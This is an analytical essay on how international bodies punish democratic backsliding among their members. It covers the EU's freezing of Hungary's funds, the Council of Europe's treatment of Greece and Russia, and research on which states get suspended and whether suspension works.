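The regulation is narrower than Article 7. The Commission must show that a breach of the rule of law affects, or seriously risks affecting, the EU's budget or financial interests "in a sufficiently direct way". It can act over rigged procurement or prosecutors who ignore fraud. A government that takes over television stations may damage democracy just as badly without triggering the regulation.

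Hungary and Poland blocked the EU's seven-year budget in November 2020 because a new regulation would let the EU withhold money from members that breached the rule of law. They dropped their veto after EU leaders agreed that the Commission would not apply the regulation until the Court of Justice had reviewed it. The Court upheld the regulation in February 2022. The Commission opened the first case, against Hungary, that April, three weeks after Orbán had won another election.

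The Council adopted its measures on 15 December 2022. According to a Commission statement republished in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission considers that Hungary has not sufficiently addressed breaches*, they concerned procurement, prosecutors, conflicts of interest, corruption and the trusts that ran many Hungarian universities. The Council barred the trusts from new EU grants. It also suspended about €6.3 billion, or 55% of the commitments to three programmes of cohesion funding, the EU's aid to poorer regions. The Commission had recommended suspending 65%, or about €7.5 billion. Governments settled on the lower figure in negotiations in which Hungary also dropped its objections to aid for Ukraine and a global minimum tax on companies.

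The EU withheld more money under two other sets of rules than under the 2020 regulation. Cohesion payments depended on compliance with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and payments from the post-pandemic recovery fund depended on agreed reforms, or "milestones". The EU withheld Poland's money under these rules, since the Council never used the regulation against Poland.

| Money for Hungary | Main conditions | Amount withheld | Position in late 2026 |
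|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion funds under the 2020 regulation | Procurement, anti-corruption and conflict-of-interest rules | About €6.3 billion from December 2022 | €4.2 billion released in October 2026 |
| Cohesion funds under the Charter | Independent courts, academic freedom, minority and asylum rights | Payments from a budget of about €22 billion, which includes the €6.3 billion above | €10.2 billion released in December 2023; a further €2.2 billion tied to academic freedom |
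| Recovery fund | Court and anti-corruption milestones | About €10 billion | Commission reviewing Hungary's claim in October 2026 |

The €4.2 billion released in 2026 was less than the sum suspended in 2022 because frozen commitments expire. Hungary permanently lost about €1 billion at the end of 2024 and a similar amount a year later. The regulation therefore penalises a government more than an ordinary delay would, because one that reforms too late cannot recover all the money.

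### What Orbán conceded

The model helps to explain Hungary's response. If a government expects a 90% chance of losing money worth 20 to it, complying is worth 18, which outweighs a loss of 10 from passing a procurement law but not a loss of 50 from reforming the courts. Orbán's government set up an anti-corruption authority and in 2023 passed a law giving judges' own representatives more power, but it kept political influence over the university trusts. The Commission found that a law the government submitted in December 2024 still failed to deal with conflicts of interest on the trusts' boards.

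The release of the €10.2 billion also showed how Hungary's veto could affect a supposedly technical decision. In December 2023 the Commission judged that the new law met its conditions on the courts, although Portfolio's *European Commission unblocks €10.2 billion of cohesion funds for Hungary* (2023) notes that €6.35 billion remained blocked under the regulation. The next day Orbán left the room at a summit while the other leaders agreed to open accession talks with Ukraine. The Commission denied making a bargain, and the law had made real changes, but the European Parliament thought the decision premature and sued the Commission. Even when a decision does not require unanimity, a government can use its veto in another area to influence it.

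Hungary under Orbán and Poland both stayed in the Union, whereas Zimbabwe left the Commonwealth and the Sahel's juntas left ECOWAS when relations deteriorated. EU membership brings open markets, the right to work in other member states and large payments, and it is popular with Hungarian and Polish voters. The EU could therefore press both governments for years with little risk that they would leave, though neither gave up control of the judiciary while in power.

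### After the April 2026 election

Hungarians voted Orbán out in April 2026, and Péter Magyar, who had promised to get the frozen money released, took office in May. On 29 May he and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, presented an agreement covering €16.4 billion. Brussels Signal's *Brussels unblocks €16.4 billion for Hungary after Magyar agrees reforms* (2026) divides this into €10 billion from the recovery fund, €4.2 billion in cohesion money under the regulation and €2.2 billion more. Hungary agreed to phase out the trusts in return for the €2.2 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *Hungary's €10b EU funding hinges on rule-of-law pledges and reforms* (2026).

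In September, Hungary notified the Commission under the regulation of its reforms. Two weeks later the Commission proposed lifting the measures. By 13 October the Council had agreed, restoring the €4.2 billion and letting the trusts' universities back into EU exchange and research programmes. Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026) reports the Hungarian government's claim that it had amended more than 100 pieces of legislation. The programmes could resume in spring 2027.

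To receive the recovery money, Hungary had to carry out its plan by the end of August 2026. On 31 August, Zsiros (2026) reported in *Hungary says it has met all conditions* that the government said it had reached every milestone. In October, Freund (2026) wrote in *Ungarn erfüllt Bedingungen für Freigabe von EU-Milliarden* that the Commission was still examining the claim. Daniel Freund, a Green member of the European Parliament and a persistent critic of Orbán, had just visited Budapest with two colleagues. They found that the reforms largely met the Commission's conditions, but that it was not yet clear how the new laws would work in practice.

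Magyar could comply quickly because he owed nothing to the officials Orbán had installed, and stronger anti-corruption bodies were part of his own programme. His speed is therefore weak evidence that withholding money can change a government that depends on captured institutions. Frozen funds may have helped to defeat Orbán by adding to Hungary's economic trouble and giving Magyar a concrete promise to make. But inflation, poor public services and corruption scandals would have hurt Orbán anyway, and the election result does not show how much each factor contributed.

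The Article 7 procedure has been slower to end than the financial measures. In June, Magyar hoped it could close by October or November, Daily News Hungary reported. The centre-right European People's Party, the largest group in the European Parliament, called for it to end in *End Article 7 proceedings against Hungary*, arguing that Hungary no longer breached EU values. Magyar's party belongs to that group, as Fidesz did until 2021. By September, MEPs expected to visit Hungary in October and take a final decision in early 2027, according to Euronews' *MEPs on track to end article 7 against Hungary* (2026).

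That timetable now looks less certain. In December the Socialists were demanding further democratic reforms, and Euronews' *Socialists put brakes on Hungary's bid to end EU rule-of-law scrutiny* (2026) reports that the issue had become tied up with talks about the Parliament's mid-term reshuffle. The Commission could withdraw its own proposal against Poland, but the Parliament made the one against Hungary, so its parties can bargain over when to drop it. Neither way of closing a case requires an independent body to confirm that the damage has been repaired.

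### Fewer vetoes for new members

Hungary's use of its veto has made other governments wary of giving one to each new member. In October 2025 Anton Hofreiter, who chairs the German parliament's European affairs committee, proposed that new members give up their vetoes until the EU decides most matters by majority vote. The following month the Commission said that future accession treaties should contain stronger safeguards against backsliding.

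Bulgaria and Romania offer a partial precedent. After they joined in 2007, the Commission kept reporting on their courts and their efforts against corruption. The reports carried little threat, but some members cited them when refusing to let the two countries into the Schengen area, where travellers cross borders without passport checks. In the model's terms, those members withheld part of the reward after accession. Both countries waited until 2025 for full entry, and the long delay made the promise less credible.

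A temporary limit on new members' vetoes would withhold a different part of the reward of membership. It would reduce the power of a new member whose government turned against democratic checks, and might persuade hesitant governments to admit candidates sooner. But Montenegro or Albania would start with fewer rights because of what Hungary did, while an existing member whose democracy was declining would keep its full voting rights. A limit tied to each state's conduct would be fairer, but somebody would have to judge that conduct, which the Council has avoided doing under Article 7.

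The scope and duration of the waiver would also matter. If it covered foreign policy and enlargement but not Article 7, a newcomer could still protect an accused ally by voting against a finding of serious breach. If it ended after a fixed period, the newcomer would regain its veto whether or not its courts were still independent. Under Hofreiter's proposal, it would end only when the Union had changed its voting rules. That change needs the consent of every existing member, including those that value their vetoes most, so a single older member could keep newcomers without a veto for as long as it objected.

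## Expulsion and withdrawal: the Council of Europe

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation based in Strasbourg and separate from the European Union. Ten states founded it in 1949, and it now has 46 members, including all 27 EU states. Unlike the EU, it can expel a member, but it has expelled only Russia, in March 2022. Greece withdrew in December 1969, when its military government was about to lose a vote on suspension. Membership matters to ordinary people because every member now has to join the European Convention on Human Rights, a separate treaty that lets people take their own government to the European Court of Human Rights.

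### The Statute and the Assembly

The Council of Europe's founding treaty, the Statute (1949), sets the terms of membership. Under Article 3, every member must accept the rule of law and human rights for everyone within its jurisdiction, and must "collaborate sincerely and effectively" in the Council's aims. The article does not mention elections, and the word "democracy" appears in the preamble rather than in the membership rules.

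Foreign ministers or their deputies sit in the Committee of Ministers, where each state has one vote. Under Article 4, the Committee may invite any European state to join if it considers that state able and willing to meet Article 3. An invitation needs the votes of two thirds of all members.

Article 7 lets a member withdraw by giving notice. The withdrawal takes effect at the end of the year, or at the end of the following year if the notice comes in the last three months. If a member has seriously violated Article 3, Article 8 lets the ministers suspend its rights of representation and ask it to withdraw. If it refuses, they may end its membership from a date they choose. Each decision needs two thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all members, so two governments cannot block action against each other the way Hungary and Poland could in the EU.

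The Parliamentary Assembly, which consists of delegations from national parliaments, cannot suspend or expel a state. But it makes its own rules of procedure, and under them it decides whether to accept each delegation's credentials. One ground for rejecting a delegation is that its state has seriously violated the Council's principles, even if nobody disputes who the state's parliamentarians are. At the UN, credentials disputes are usually about which government represents a state. Until 2019 the Assembly could also accept a delegation but take away its vote.

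### Greece, 1967 to 1974

On 21 April 1967, weeks before an election, army officers seized power in Greece. They arrested thousands of opponents and dissolved parliament, which left the country without a delegation in the Assembly. Greece had not given individuals the right to complain under the Convention, so only another state could bring a case. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands did so that September, and in March 1968 the three Scandinavian governments added allegations of torture.

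The complaints went to the European Commission of Human Rights, which investigated cases at the time. The junta argued that the threat of a communist takeover justified emergency measures. The Convention lets states set aside some rights in an emergency, though never the ban on torture. However, the Commission found that no takeover had been imminent. Its investigators heard 88 witnesses and travelled to Greece in March 1969. They cut the visit short when the authorities kept them out of places that held political prisoners. Of 30 alleged cases of torture, the Commission considered 11 proved beyond reasonable doubt, and Greek obstruction prevented it from finishing its investigation of many of the others. It concluded that torture was a systematic practice, because it was repeated and the authorities tolerated it.

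The Committee of Ministers met in Paris on 12 December 1969 to consider a draft resolution to suspend Greece. Eleven governments sponsored it, one short of the 12 votes needed if all 18 members voted. According to a British minister's account to the House of Lords (UK Parliament, *HL Deb 16 December 1969 vol 306 cc980-5*, 1969), the Greek foreign minister, Panagiotis Pipinelis, saw from the speeches that most colleagues favoured suspension and announced that Greece was leaving. The ministers dropped the suspension but declared that Greece had seriously violated Article 3.

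Because Greece gave notice in December, it legally remained a member until the end of 1970, although it took no further part. In April 1970, the ministers endorsed the Commission's findings and published its report. The Council of Europe's *Resolution DH (70) 1 of the Committee of Ministers* (1970) also records that the junta had called the report "null and void" and was not prepared to comply. Greece left the Convention in June 1970.

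The junta stayed in power for four and a half years after taking Greece out of the Council of Europe. It fell in July 1974, after it had backed a coup in Cyprus and Turkey had invaded the island in response. The defeat in Cyprus explains the timing of its fall much better than the isolation caused by leaving the Council. The new civilian government brought Greece back in that November.

Greece remained in NATO throughout. The British minister told the Lords that acting against Greece there would weaken the alliance's defences without helping the Greek people. Governments that insisted on democracy in the Council of Europe did not require it in NATO. They were also more lenient in the Council when Turkey's army took power in 1980. The Assembly had no Turkish delegation for more than two years, but the ministers did not suspend Turkey.

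### Russia's admission and its lost votes

Russia joined the Council in February 1996. Lawyers who examined its legal system for the Assembly had reported in 1994 that it did not meet the Council's standards, and its army was fighting a brutal war in Chechnya. Supporters of admission argued that membership would do more for reform than isolation would. Russia's promises included abolishing the death penalty within three years. It stopped executions but never ratified the treaty that bans them. The EU makes candidates reform before they join, but the Council admitted Russia first and then had little left to offer in exchange for reform.

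The Assembly suspended the Russian delegation's voting rights for some months in 2000 over abuses in Chechnya. It did so again in April 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, and also barred the delegation from its leading bodies and from observing elections. In January 2015 it renewed the suspension of voting rights by 160 votes to 42. Russia sent no delegation from 2016 to 2018, and in June 2017 it stopped paying its contributions. Throughout the dispute, Russia kept its seat and vote in the Committee of Ministers.

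In June 2019 the Assembly (PACE) gave way, deciding by 118 votes to 62, with 10 abstentions, that a challenge to members' credentials could no longer take away their rights to vote and speak. It accepted a full Russian delegation the same week, although Russia still held Crimea. According to PACE's summary of the resolution, supporters wanted to ensure that states could exercise their right to be represented in both the Assembly and the Committee of Ministers. Michel Waelbroeck, a professor of European law, objected beforehand that the Assembly would lose one of its most effective means of defending the Council's principles. In *PACE resolution to lift sanctions on Russia*, he also warned of serious damage to the Council's credibility. Many parliamentarians regarded Russia's unpaid contributions as blackmail, and the sequence of events strongly supports that view.

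### Three weeks in 2022

The Committee of Ministers suspended Russia's rights of representation on 25 February 2022, the day after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2022)1 on legal and financial consequences of the suspension* (2022) left Russia bound by the European Convention on Human Rights and kept the Russian judge in office. People could still bring complaints against Russia, and Russia still owed its financial contributions.

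On 15 March, while the ministers were consulting the Assembly about further measures, Russia gave notice that it was withdrawing from the Council and said it also intended to leave the Convention. The Assembly voted unanimously that day that Russia could no longer be a member, and on 16 March the ministers ended its membership with immediate effect. Under Article 7, Russia's withdrawal would not have taken effect until the end of the year.

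| Period | Committee of Ministers | Parliamentary Assembly | Complaints to the Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2014 to June 2019 | Seat and vote | No vote in 2014 and 2015; no delegation from 2016 | Yes |
| June 2019 to 25 February 2022 | Seat and vote | Seat and vote | Yes |
| 25 February to 16 March 2022 | No vote; may attend only to discuss judgments | Excluded | Yes |
| 16 March to 16 September 2022 | Same | Excluded | Yes |
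| Since 16 September 2022 | Same | Excluded | Only about events up to that date |

### Does the Council exclude autocracies?

Russia's expulsion is weak evidence that the Council of Europe enforces democracy as a condition of membership. *Resolution CM/Res(2022)2* (2022), which ended Russia's membership, cites the aggression against Ukraine as the serious violation of Article 3 and does not mention elections or repression at home. Freedom House had rated Russia Not Free since its report for 2004. For 17 years the Committee of Ministers did not use Article 8, which allows it to suspend or expel members, even as the government jailed opponents and rewrote the constitution so that President Vladimir Putin could stay in office. The Committee also did not use it in 2014, when Russia attacked Ukraine and annexed Crimea.

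Azerbaijan and Türkiye, which Freedom House also rates Not Free, are still members. The Assembly refused to accept Azerbaijan's delegation in January 2024, partly over political prisoners and the conduct of elections, but the country remained a member and bound by the Convention.

Two other cases give the claim more support. Belarus has never joined, and the Assembly withdrew its guest status in 1997 after President Alexander Lukashenko extended his powers through a disputed referendum. In 1969 most ministers were ready to suspend Greece over its government's treatment of its own people. The Council has therefore sometimes kept out or put pressure on a government because of how it ruled. But it has never expelled one for that reason, and a country that became an autocracy after joining has usually kept its seat.

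### What Russians lost

A state that leaves the Convention remains bound by it for six months. The Court applied that period to Russia's expulsion, so Russia ceased to be a party on 16 September 2022. The Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2022)3* (2022) confirms that the Court can still judge events up to that date and that Russia must carry out the judgments. The Court cannot hear complaints about anything Russia did after that date, including torture by its police and abuses of Ukrainians by its forces.

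Russia disputes that the European Convention on Human Rights bound it for six months after its expulsion. Irish Legal News' *Russia officially no longer party to ECHR* reports that Russia claims it left the Council of Europe before it was expelled, and that the Convention stopped applying to it immediately. In June 2022, Russia adopted a law allowing it to ignore judgments the European Court of Human Rights made after 15 March.

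The Court had 17,450 Russian complaints pending that September and continued to decide them without Russia's participation. In July 2025 it held Russia responsible for a pattern of violations in Ukraine and for the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 in 2014. It delivered 156 judgments against Russia in 2025 and found at least one violation in 153 of them (European Court of Human Rights, *Russia*, 2026).

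On 3 September 2026 the Court announced that it was dropping 879 of the remaining complaints, the oldest from 2007, without finding them unfounded. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet that reviewed the decision, reports that the judges cited Russia's complete refusal to cooperate and the burden on applicants from the other 46 countries. The Court kept about 5,700 complaints connected with armed conflicts, and it may restore the dropped ones if circumstances change, for example if Russia returns to the Convention.

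More than 1,500 people and organisations had brought the 879 cases, according to *We Are Outraged by the ECHR’s Decision to Strike Out 879 Applications* (2026) by Memorial, a Russian human rights group. Memorial argues that saving money cannot justify abandoning the cases, because the Convention requires the Court to continue a case when respect for human rights requires it. The objection has force because the Court had already dealt with about 17,000 Russian complaints unrelated to armed conflict since September 2022, and the last 879 would have added little to that total, although many of the 879 needed individual review.

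### Keeping a bad member under a court

Many Russian human rights activists opposed expulsion because it would end their clients' access to the Court in Strasbourg. The Netherlands Helsinki Committee's *PACE Seeks to Strengthen Council of Europe and Prevent Russia’s Departure* (2019) describes how civil society groups lobbied the Assembly that year to keep Russia in. In Meduza's *Europe’s human rights court drops 879 Russian complaints* (2026), the Russian lawyer Vadim Prokhorov recalls that in the early 2000s the government took steps in response to the Court's first major rulings, but later only paid compensation. Even then, applicants also received an independent finding that the state had wronged them, which could support a claim for asylum.

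The opposing argument is that a member that openly disobeys a court damages it for everyone. Other governments can see that disobedience has few consequences, and until 2022 Russian diplomats voted in the committee that supervises how other states carry out judgments. The case of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny shows how little the Court could do by the end of Russia's membership. In February 2021 it told Russia to release him, and Russia refused. In February 2026, two years after he died in a penal colony, the Court ruled that his imprisonment had violated his right to life.

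Which argument is stronger depends on how the government responds to judgments. While Russia was changing some practices and paying compensation, expulsion would have harmed its people more than it helped the Court. By 2021 the Court could no longer protect the Kremlin's main opponents, but it still helped people whose complaints were less political. After March 2022 Russia also stopped paying compensation. A second lawyer told Meduza that the rulings now make no practical difference. The third, Maxim Olenichev, values them as a record and notes that unpaid compensation gathers interest. The Assembly's later platform for Russian democratic forces gives some of the government's opponents a way to be heard, but it cannot award them anything.

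The ministers could have stopped at suspension, which removed Russia's representatives but left its people's access to the Court intact. Russia's notice of withdrawal on 15 March suggests that this access would soon have ended anyway. But Russia gave notice when expulsion was already close, as Greece had done when it faced suspension, so it is hard to know whether Russia would have stayed under the Court if it had only been suspended.

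## Which states are suspended, and what suspension changes

The African Union suspended Guinea-Bissau two days after a coup, while the Council of Europe kept Russia as a member through years of repression. A few cases like these cannot show whether organisations systematically favour some kinds of state, or whether suspension usually helps to restore democracy, so political scientists have compared many cases. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025) built the main data set, in *Exit from International Organizations*, by looking for every voluntary or forced departure from 534 organisations since 1914.

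Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas explain in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026) that they relied mainly on press reports, and added evidence from archives, because no common register records departures from international organisations. Journalists are more likely to cover a suspension after a coup than one over unpaid fees in a small technical body. The data may therefore overstate the share of suspensions that concern democracy.

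### How often organisations suspend members

The data set contains 101 suspensions between 1939 and 2022, compared with 387 withdrawals since 1914, according to the two researchers' summary in Good Authority, *Good to know exiting an international organization*. The suspensions include expulsions, because only a handful of expulsions proved permanent. Almost 70% of the suspensions followed political backsliding, which the researchers define broadly to include coups, serious election irregularities and large declines in democracy or human rights. That is about 70 suspensions in 84 years, or less than one a year worldwide.

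Suspensions became more common from the late 1990s, peaked in 2013 and then declined until 2022, when the data end. Coups were rare for much of the decline, which probably explains part of it. Elected governments in several regions were weakening courts and media during those years, but organisations seldom suspend a member for that. The African Union alone has imposed ten suspensions since 2019, four of them after the data end.

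A few organisations account for most suspensions. For the years 1991 to 2014, *Incidences of Membership Suspension* (Hardt and Sasley, 2018) counts ten by the African Union and its predecessor, two by the Arab League, one by the Organization of American States, and none by the European Union or the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). The EU had far less reason to suspend a member, since none had a coup in that period, so the counts do not rank the organisations by their commitment to democracy. ASEAN suspended nobody even though Thailand's army seized power in 1991, 2006 and 2014.

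Studies differ even on the number of suspensions. *The Punishment Phase* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2014), an early version of the research, lists ten African Union suspensions between 2008 and 2013 and four between 2000 and 2007, well above Hardt and Sasley's total for a longer period. Researchers have to decide, for example, whether a second coup in a country already under suspension counts as a new case. There are so few cases that choices like this can change the results.

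### Why some violators escape

An organisation with a democracy clause may never enforce it. In 2014 von Borzyskowski and Vabulas examined the charters of 229 organisations and found that 77 provided for suspension and 30 mentioned democracy. Only 18 combined a power to suspend with a commitment to democracy, human rights or the rule of law, and only five of those 18 had ever suspended a state for political backsliding.

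Organisations without such a clause have sometimes suspended members anyway. If enough members want to exclude a state, they can usually find a legal argument for doing so. Many bodies excluded Russia in the same way after 2022, although the reason was its invasion of Ukraine. Buscemi's *Outcasting the Aggressor* examines the legality of measures that had no explicit basis in the organisations' own rules.

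The text of an organisation's charter only partly explains which states it suspends. *Credible Commitments?* (2019), by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, examines why organisations that profess democratic commitments suspend some violators and keep others. It combines a global record of suspensions from 1980 to 2010 with data on the commitments in each charter. The study found that geopolitically important states, particularly those with large oil resources, were less likely to be suspended. Suspensions were also rarer in organisations whose size or voting rules gave more governments a chance to block them.

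The table collects the statistical results from the researchers' work between 2014 and 2026. The last column lists ways each pattern could arise without any government deliberately protecting a friendly state.

| Feature of the case | Chance of suspension | Explanation without favouritism |
|---|---|---|
| The state has large oil resources | Lower | Members fear that instability there would harm many other countries |
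| The state has a large economy | Lower | It depends less on the organisation, so suspension would have less effect |
| The state is allied with a regional power | Lower | The ally may be able to apply pressure privately |
| The violation is severe | Higher | Members can agree more easily on what happened |
| The state has faced suspension before | Higher | Members believe that suspension worked last time |
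| The organisation has many members or a strict voting rule | Lower | Agreement is harder to reach, whoever the accused is |
| The organisation's members are more democratic | Higher | More governments accept the standard and apply it at home |

Russia is one of the world's largest oil producers, and the Council of Europe expelled it for invading Ukraine. This does not contradict the 2019 study's finding that oil producers tend to be protected from suspension, because the study does not cover invasions. In an AI organisation, a member with a large share of the world's computing power would probably be protected in a similar way.

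Alliance with the United States is a less certain protection. In the 2014 study, US allies seemed less likely to be suspended over human rights, but the relationship was not statistically significant and could have arisen by chance. The later work finds a significant effect for alliances with regional powers.

Under different voting rules, the same level of disapproval can produce a suspension in one organisation and none in another. Suppose that each of the other governments independently has a 90% chance of supporting a suspension, and that none abstains. In Mercosur in 2012, where three governments had to agree, the chance that all three would do so is 73% (0.9³). In the European Union, where 26 leaders must agree that a serious breach exists, the chance is about 6% (0.9²⁶). If 24 of 34 votes are enough, as in the OAS when it had 35 members, it is above 99%. Real governments influence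 one another, so these figures are not forecasts.

Comparing how different organisations treat a shared member is also useful, because the country's oil, allies and offence are the same in each case. The African Union suspended Egypt in July 2013, while many Arab leaders congratulated its new president. After Haiti's president left office in disputed circumstances in 2004, the Caribbean Community suspended the country, but the OAS did not. These differences must come from the organisations' rules, their members' interests or their view of what had happened.

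### Bias without bad faith

In *Who Is Punished?*, Donno (2010) finds that regional organisations vary greatly in how they respond to violations of democratic norms, even in democratic regions. Donno identifies two obstacles to enforcement. Members may have geopolitical interests that compete with their interest in democracy, and they may be unsure what kind of violation has occurred or how serious it is.

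Uncertainty can bias the record of suspensions even when every government votes honestly. Foreign ministers can recognise a military coup more easily than they can judge whether irregularities changed the result of an election. A government with capable lawyers, friendly judges and control of the main broadcasters can also cast more doubt on the facts than a group of junior officers can. If ministers give governments the benefit of the doubt, they will suspend well-organised governments less often than weak ones.

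Better information should reduce this kind of bias more than it reduces the effect of geopolitical interests, which offers a way to tell the two apart. The three Commonwealth leaders who agreed to suspend Zimbabwe in 2002 had an observers' report to rely on, but they disagreed a year later, although the report had not changed. The report may have made the suspension possible, but it did not show how long the suspension should last.

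Fear of instability can lead governments to spare a state from suspension even when nobody doubts the violation. The African Union (AU) may have spared Chad in 2021 for this reason, given the Chadian army's role against jihadist groups. Even if the fear was sincere and correct, this was selective enforcement, because the AU suspended other states for similar acts.

The 2014 study adds that suspension is more likely to change the behaviour of weaker states, because they often gain more from membership and have fewer alternatives. Powerful states can act alone or turn to other organisations, and suspending them may cost the organisation a large part of its budget. An organisation that used suspension only where it expected results would therefore suspend mostly weak states. But those states can reasonably call this unfair, and their governments can use the complaint to resist.

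Whatever the motive, selective enforcement weakens deterrence in the states it protects. Suppose officers value taking power at 25 and would lose 40 if their country were suspended. If they expect suspension with a probability of 90%, their expected loss is 36 and the coup is not worthwhile. If their country's oil reduces the probability to 30%, the expected loss is only 12, which is less than they would gain from taking power.

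### What suspension costs

Both withdrawal and suspension damage a state's reputation for keeping its commitments, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas. Firms that rate political risk become more likely to downgrade the state, and other governments become less likely to sign treaties with it. Its chances of winning a temporary seat on the UN Security Council also fall. These are average effects, but Zimbabwe won a seat for 2027 and 2028, more than two decades after it left the Commonwealth while suspended.

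Withdrawal and suspension may not be equally damaging, however. In *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States*, a chapter that covers only withdrawals, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025) find worse perceptions of political risk and lower investor confidence, but only limited material losses on average. They tested this on economic organisations, which make up more than half of all international organisations. They argue that these losses are limited because governments tend to leave organisations they can do without, find substitutes, or gain something from leaving.

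A suspended government may lose more than one that withdraws, because it did not choose to leave. But many suspensions, including Paraguay's from Mercosur, remove only a vote and a place at meetings.

The harm from a suspension is also difficult to separate from the harm done by the event that caused it. Investors have good reason to avoid a country after a coup even if no organisation reacts. A suspension might add information by confirming that neighbouring governments regard the new rulers as illegitimate, but a downgrade in the same month does not show how much the suspension contributed. Withdrawals provide somewhat clearer evidence, because a state can leave an organisation without any upheaval at home.

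### Whether suspended states become more democratic

Almost 80% of suspended states eventually return to the same organisation, compared with half of those that withdraw. A suspended state's return is sometimes a sign of success, since most suspension decisions set out what the state must do to return. But organisations also readmit states that have not fully met those terms. The two researchers conclude that suspension or withdrawal alone rarely leads to fundamental change.

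The return rate is a poor measure of democratic gain. Six of the Commonwealth's seven suspensions ended in readmission, but in three of those cases the coup leader was still in power. The African Union has lifted four of the suspensions it has imposed since 2019. Two of the four countries had another military takeover within about two years, and coup leaders still govern the other two.

An election held to regain membership may benefit people even if it does not make their country a democracy. *The End of Autocratic Norm Adaptation?* describes a class of more open authoritarian regimes that held competitive, though not entirely free or fair, elections and allowed limited space for opposition parties. People in such a country may have more room to organise than they would under a junta that holds no vote. Researchers who measure only whether a country has become a democracy would record no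 change.

Suspension can also help a government at home by giving it someone to blame. In Khan's interview *Dr. Felicity Vabulas on her book “Exit from International Organizations”*, Vabulas describes how Russia tried to shift attention from its own conduct to the Council of Europe's failings. The Sahel's military governments made similar accusations against ECOWAS. In *Regional sanctions and the struggle for democracy*, Hellquist and Palestini (2020) point out that regional measures differ from ordinary foreign sanctions because they are based on membership. A member that accepted the rule should find it harder to call enforcement foreign interference, but it can still dispute what democracy means or accuse the others of applying the rule unequally.

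Suspending a state might protect the organisation even if it changes nothing in that state, by showing other members and the public that the organisation takes its own standard seriously. There is little evidence either way. In Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2026), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas say they would have liked to study how exits affect organisations' own legitimacy, but did not.

### Benefits before a breakdown

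Research on membership in general is more encouraging than research on suspension. Jon Pevehouse (2002), in *With a Little Help from My Friends?*, found that new democracies tended to last longer when they joined regional organisations whose other members were mostly democratic. One explanation, which Closa Montero examines for democracy clauses in *Credible Commitments and International Organisations*, is that membership makes a promise of democracy more believable. A government that accepts a clause increases the penalties that any later opponent of democracy would face. Investors and opposition parties can then take the new system more seriously, and military officers have one more reason not to attempt a coup.

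In *How International Organizations Support Democratization*, Paul Poast and Johannes Urpelainen (2015) find evidence that membership helps democracies become stable enough that collapse is no longer likely, but no evidence that it stops fragile democracies from collapsing. This is plausible, because organisations can train officials and support new institutions over many years, whereas a coup may be over before member states can respond.

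Jacob Wobig is more optimistic about prevention. In *Defending Democracy with International Law* (2015), he finds fewer coup attempts against democracies covered by democracy clauses. The two results may be compatible. Poast and Urpelainen study organisations in general, most of which have no democracy clause, and a clause could discourage some plotters without making much difference to the overall survival of fragile democracies.

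In all three studies, members may have differed from non-members before they joined. A government committed to democracy is more likely to join a democratic organisation, and such organisations prefer stable applicants. Statistical controls for wealth, region and earlier coups reduce this bias, but they cannot capture everything that existing members knew when they admitted a country. The benefit of membership could therefore be smaller than estimated.

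These findings are compatible with the poor record of suspension, because a democracy clause may have most of its effect while a government is still democratic and has something to lose. Once officers have taken power, they face prison or worse if they give it up, and regaining a seat at a summit is a small reward by comparison. The 2019 study nevertheless weakens the argument that membership makes promises credible, because it shows that states can often break their democratic commitments and remain members. Plotters who know this have less reason to fear that a coup will end their country's membership.

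### Why the effect is hard to measure

Comparing a country before and after suspension tends to make suspension look more effective than it is. Organisations suspend members when things are at their worst, just after a coup or a massacre, and some countries would recover from that point without outside pressure. Nigeria returned to civilian rule after its military ruler died suddenly, but in a before-and-after comparison this would count as an effect of the Commonwealth's suspension.

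Comparing suspended countries with other violators can make suspension look less effective than it is, because organisations are more likely to suspend a state for a severe violation. The suspended countries may do worse than the others even if suspension helps all of them a little.

Deterrence is also hard to measure, because no data set can record the coups that officers decided not to attempt. The 2014 study notes that if the threat of suspension worked, actual suspensions would be rare. Suppose 30 groups of officers consider a coup and the threat of suspension stops 20 of them. The other 10 go ahead, organisations suspend all 10 countries, and none of the new rulers gives up power. A study of those suspensions would find a success rate of zero, although the rule had prevented two thirds of the coups. But the record would look the same if only 10 groups had ever considered a coup and the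 rule had deterred none of them.

Suspension also tends to come with other penalties, as it did for Honduras in 2009 and Niger in 2023. Researchers therefore cannot easily tell which penalty led a government to make a concession. When a government refuses to make one, they cannot tell whether suspension alone would have caused less resentment.

Researchers could get around these problems by finding something that affects a state's chance of suspension but has no other connection with its democracy. Oil revenue is unsuitable because it can also help rulers stay in power by paying for soldiers and subsidies. Voting rules look more promising because members usually write them long before a particular crisis. But organisations with strict rules also differ in region, wealth and history, and about 70 relevant suspensions are too few to separate these influences with confidence. The evidence suggests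 that suspension on its own seldom produces deep reform, but nobody has shown that having a suspension rule has no effect.

### Organisations of autocracies

Autocracies also form and use international organisations. Bae argues in *Authoritarian States and the Architecture of Global Governance* (2026) that international institutions are not inherently liberal. Debre describes in *Five Questions on How Dictators’ Clubs are Defending Autocracy* (2025) how authoritarian governments cooperate through regional organisations to protect their rule and resist pressure to democratise.

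Sometimes the protection is military. Saudi and Emirati forces entered Bahrain in the name of the Gulf Cooperation Council during mass protests in March 2011, and a Russian-led alliance sent troops to Kazakhstan during unrest in January 2022. More often it is diplomatic, as when a friendly organisation sends observers who approve a flawed election. Such organisations also give a suspended government an alternative to the body that suspended it. The Sahel's juntas, for example, had their own alliance when they left ECOWAS.

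Authoritarian members may adopt high standards on paper, so the charter of their organisation could look much like that of a democratic one. *Consultation, Co-Optation, and Crackdown* reports research by Emilie Hafner-Burton, Jon Pevehouse and Christina Schneider (2023), which found that corrupt autocracies make international commitments to good governance, but only in organisations whose members are mostly authoritarian too. Such a commitment brings some international approval, and the other members have little interest in enforcing it.

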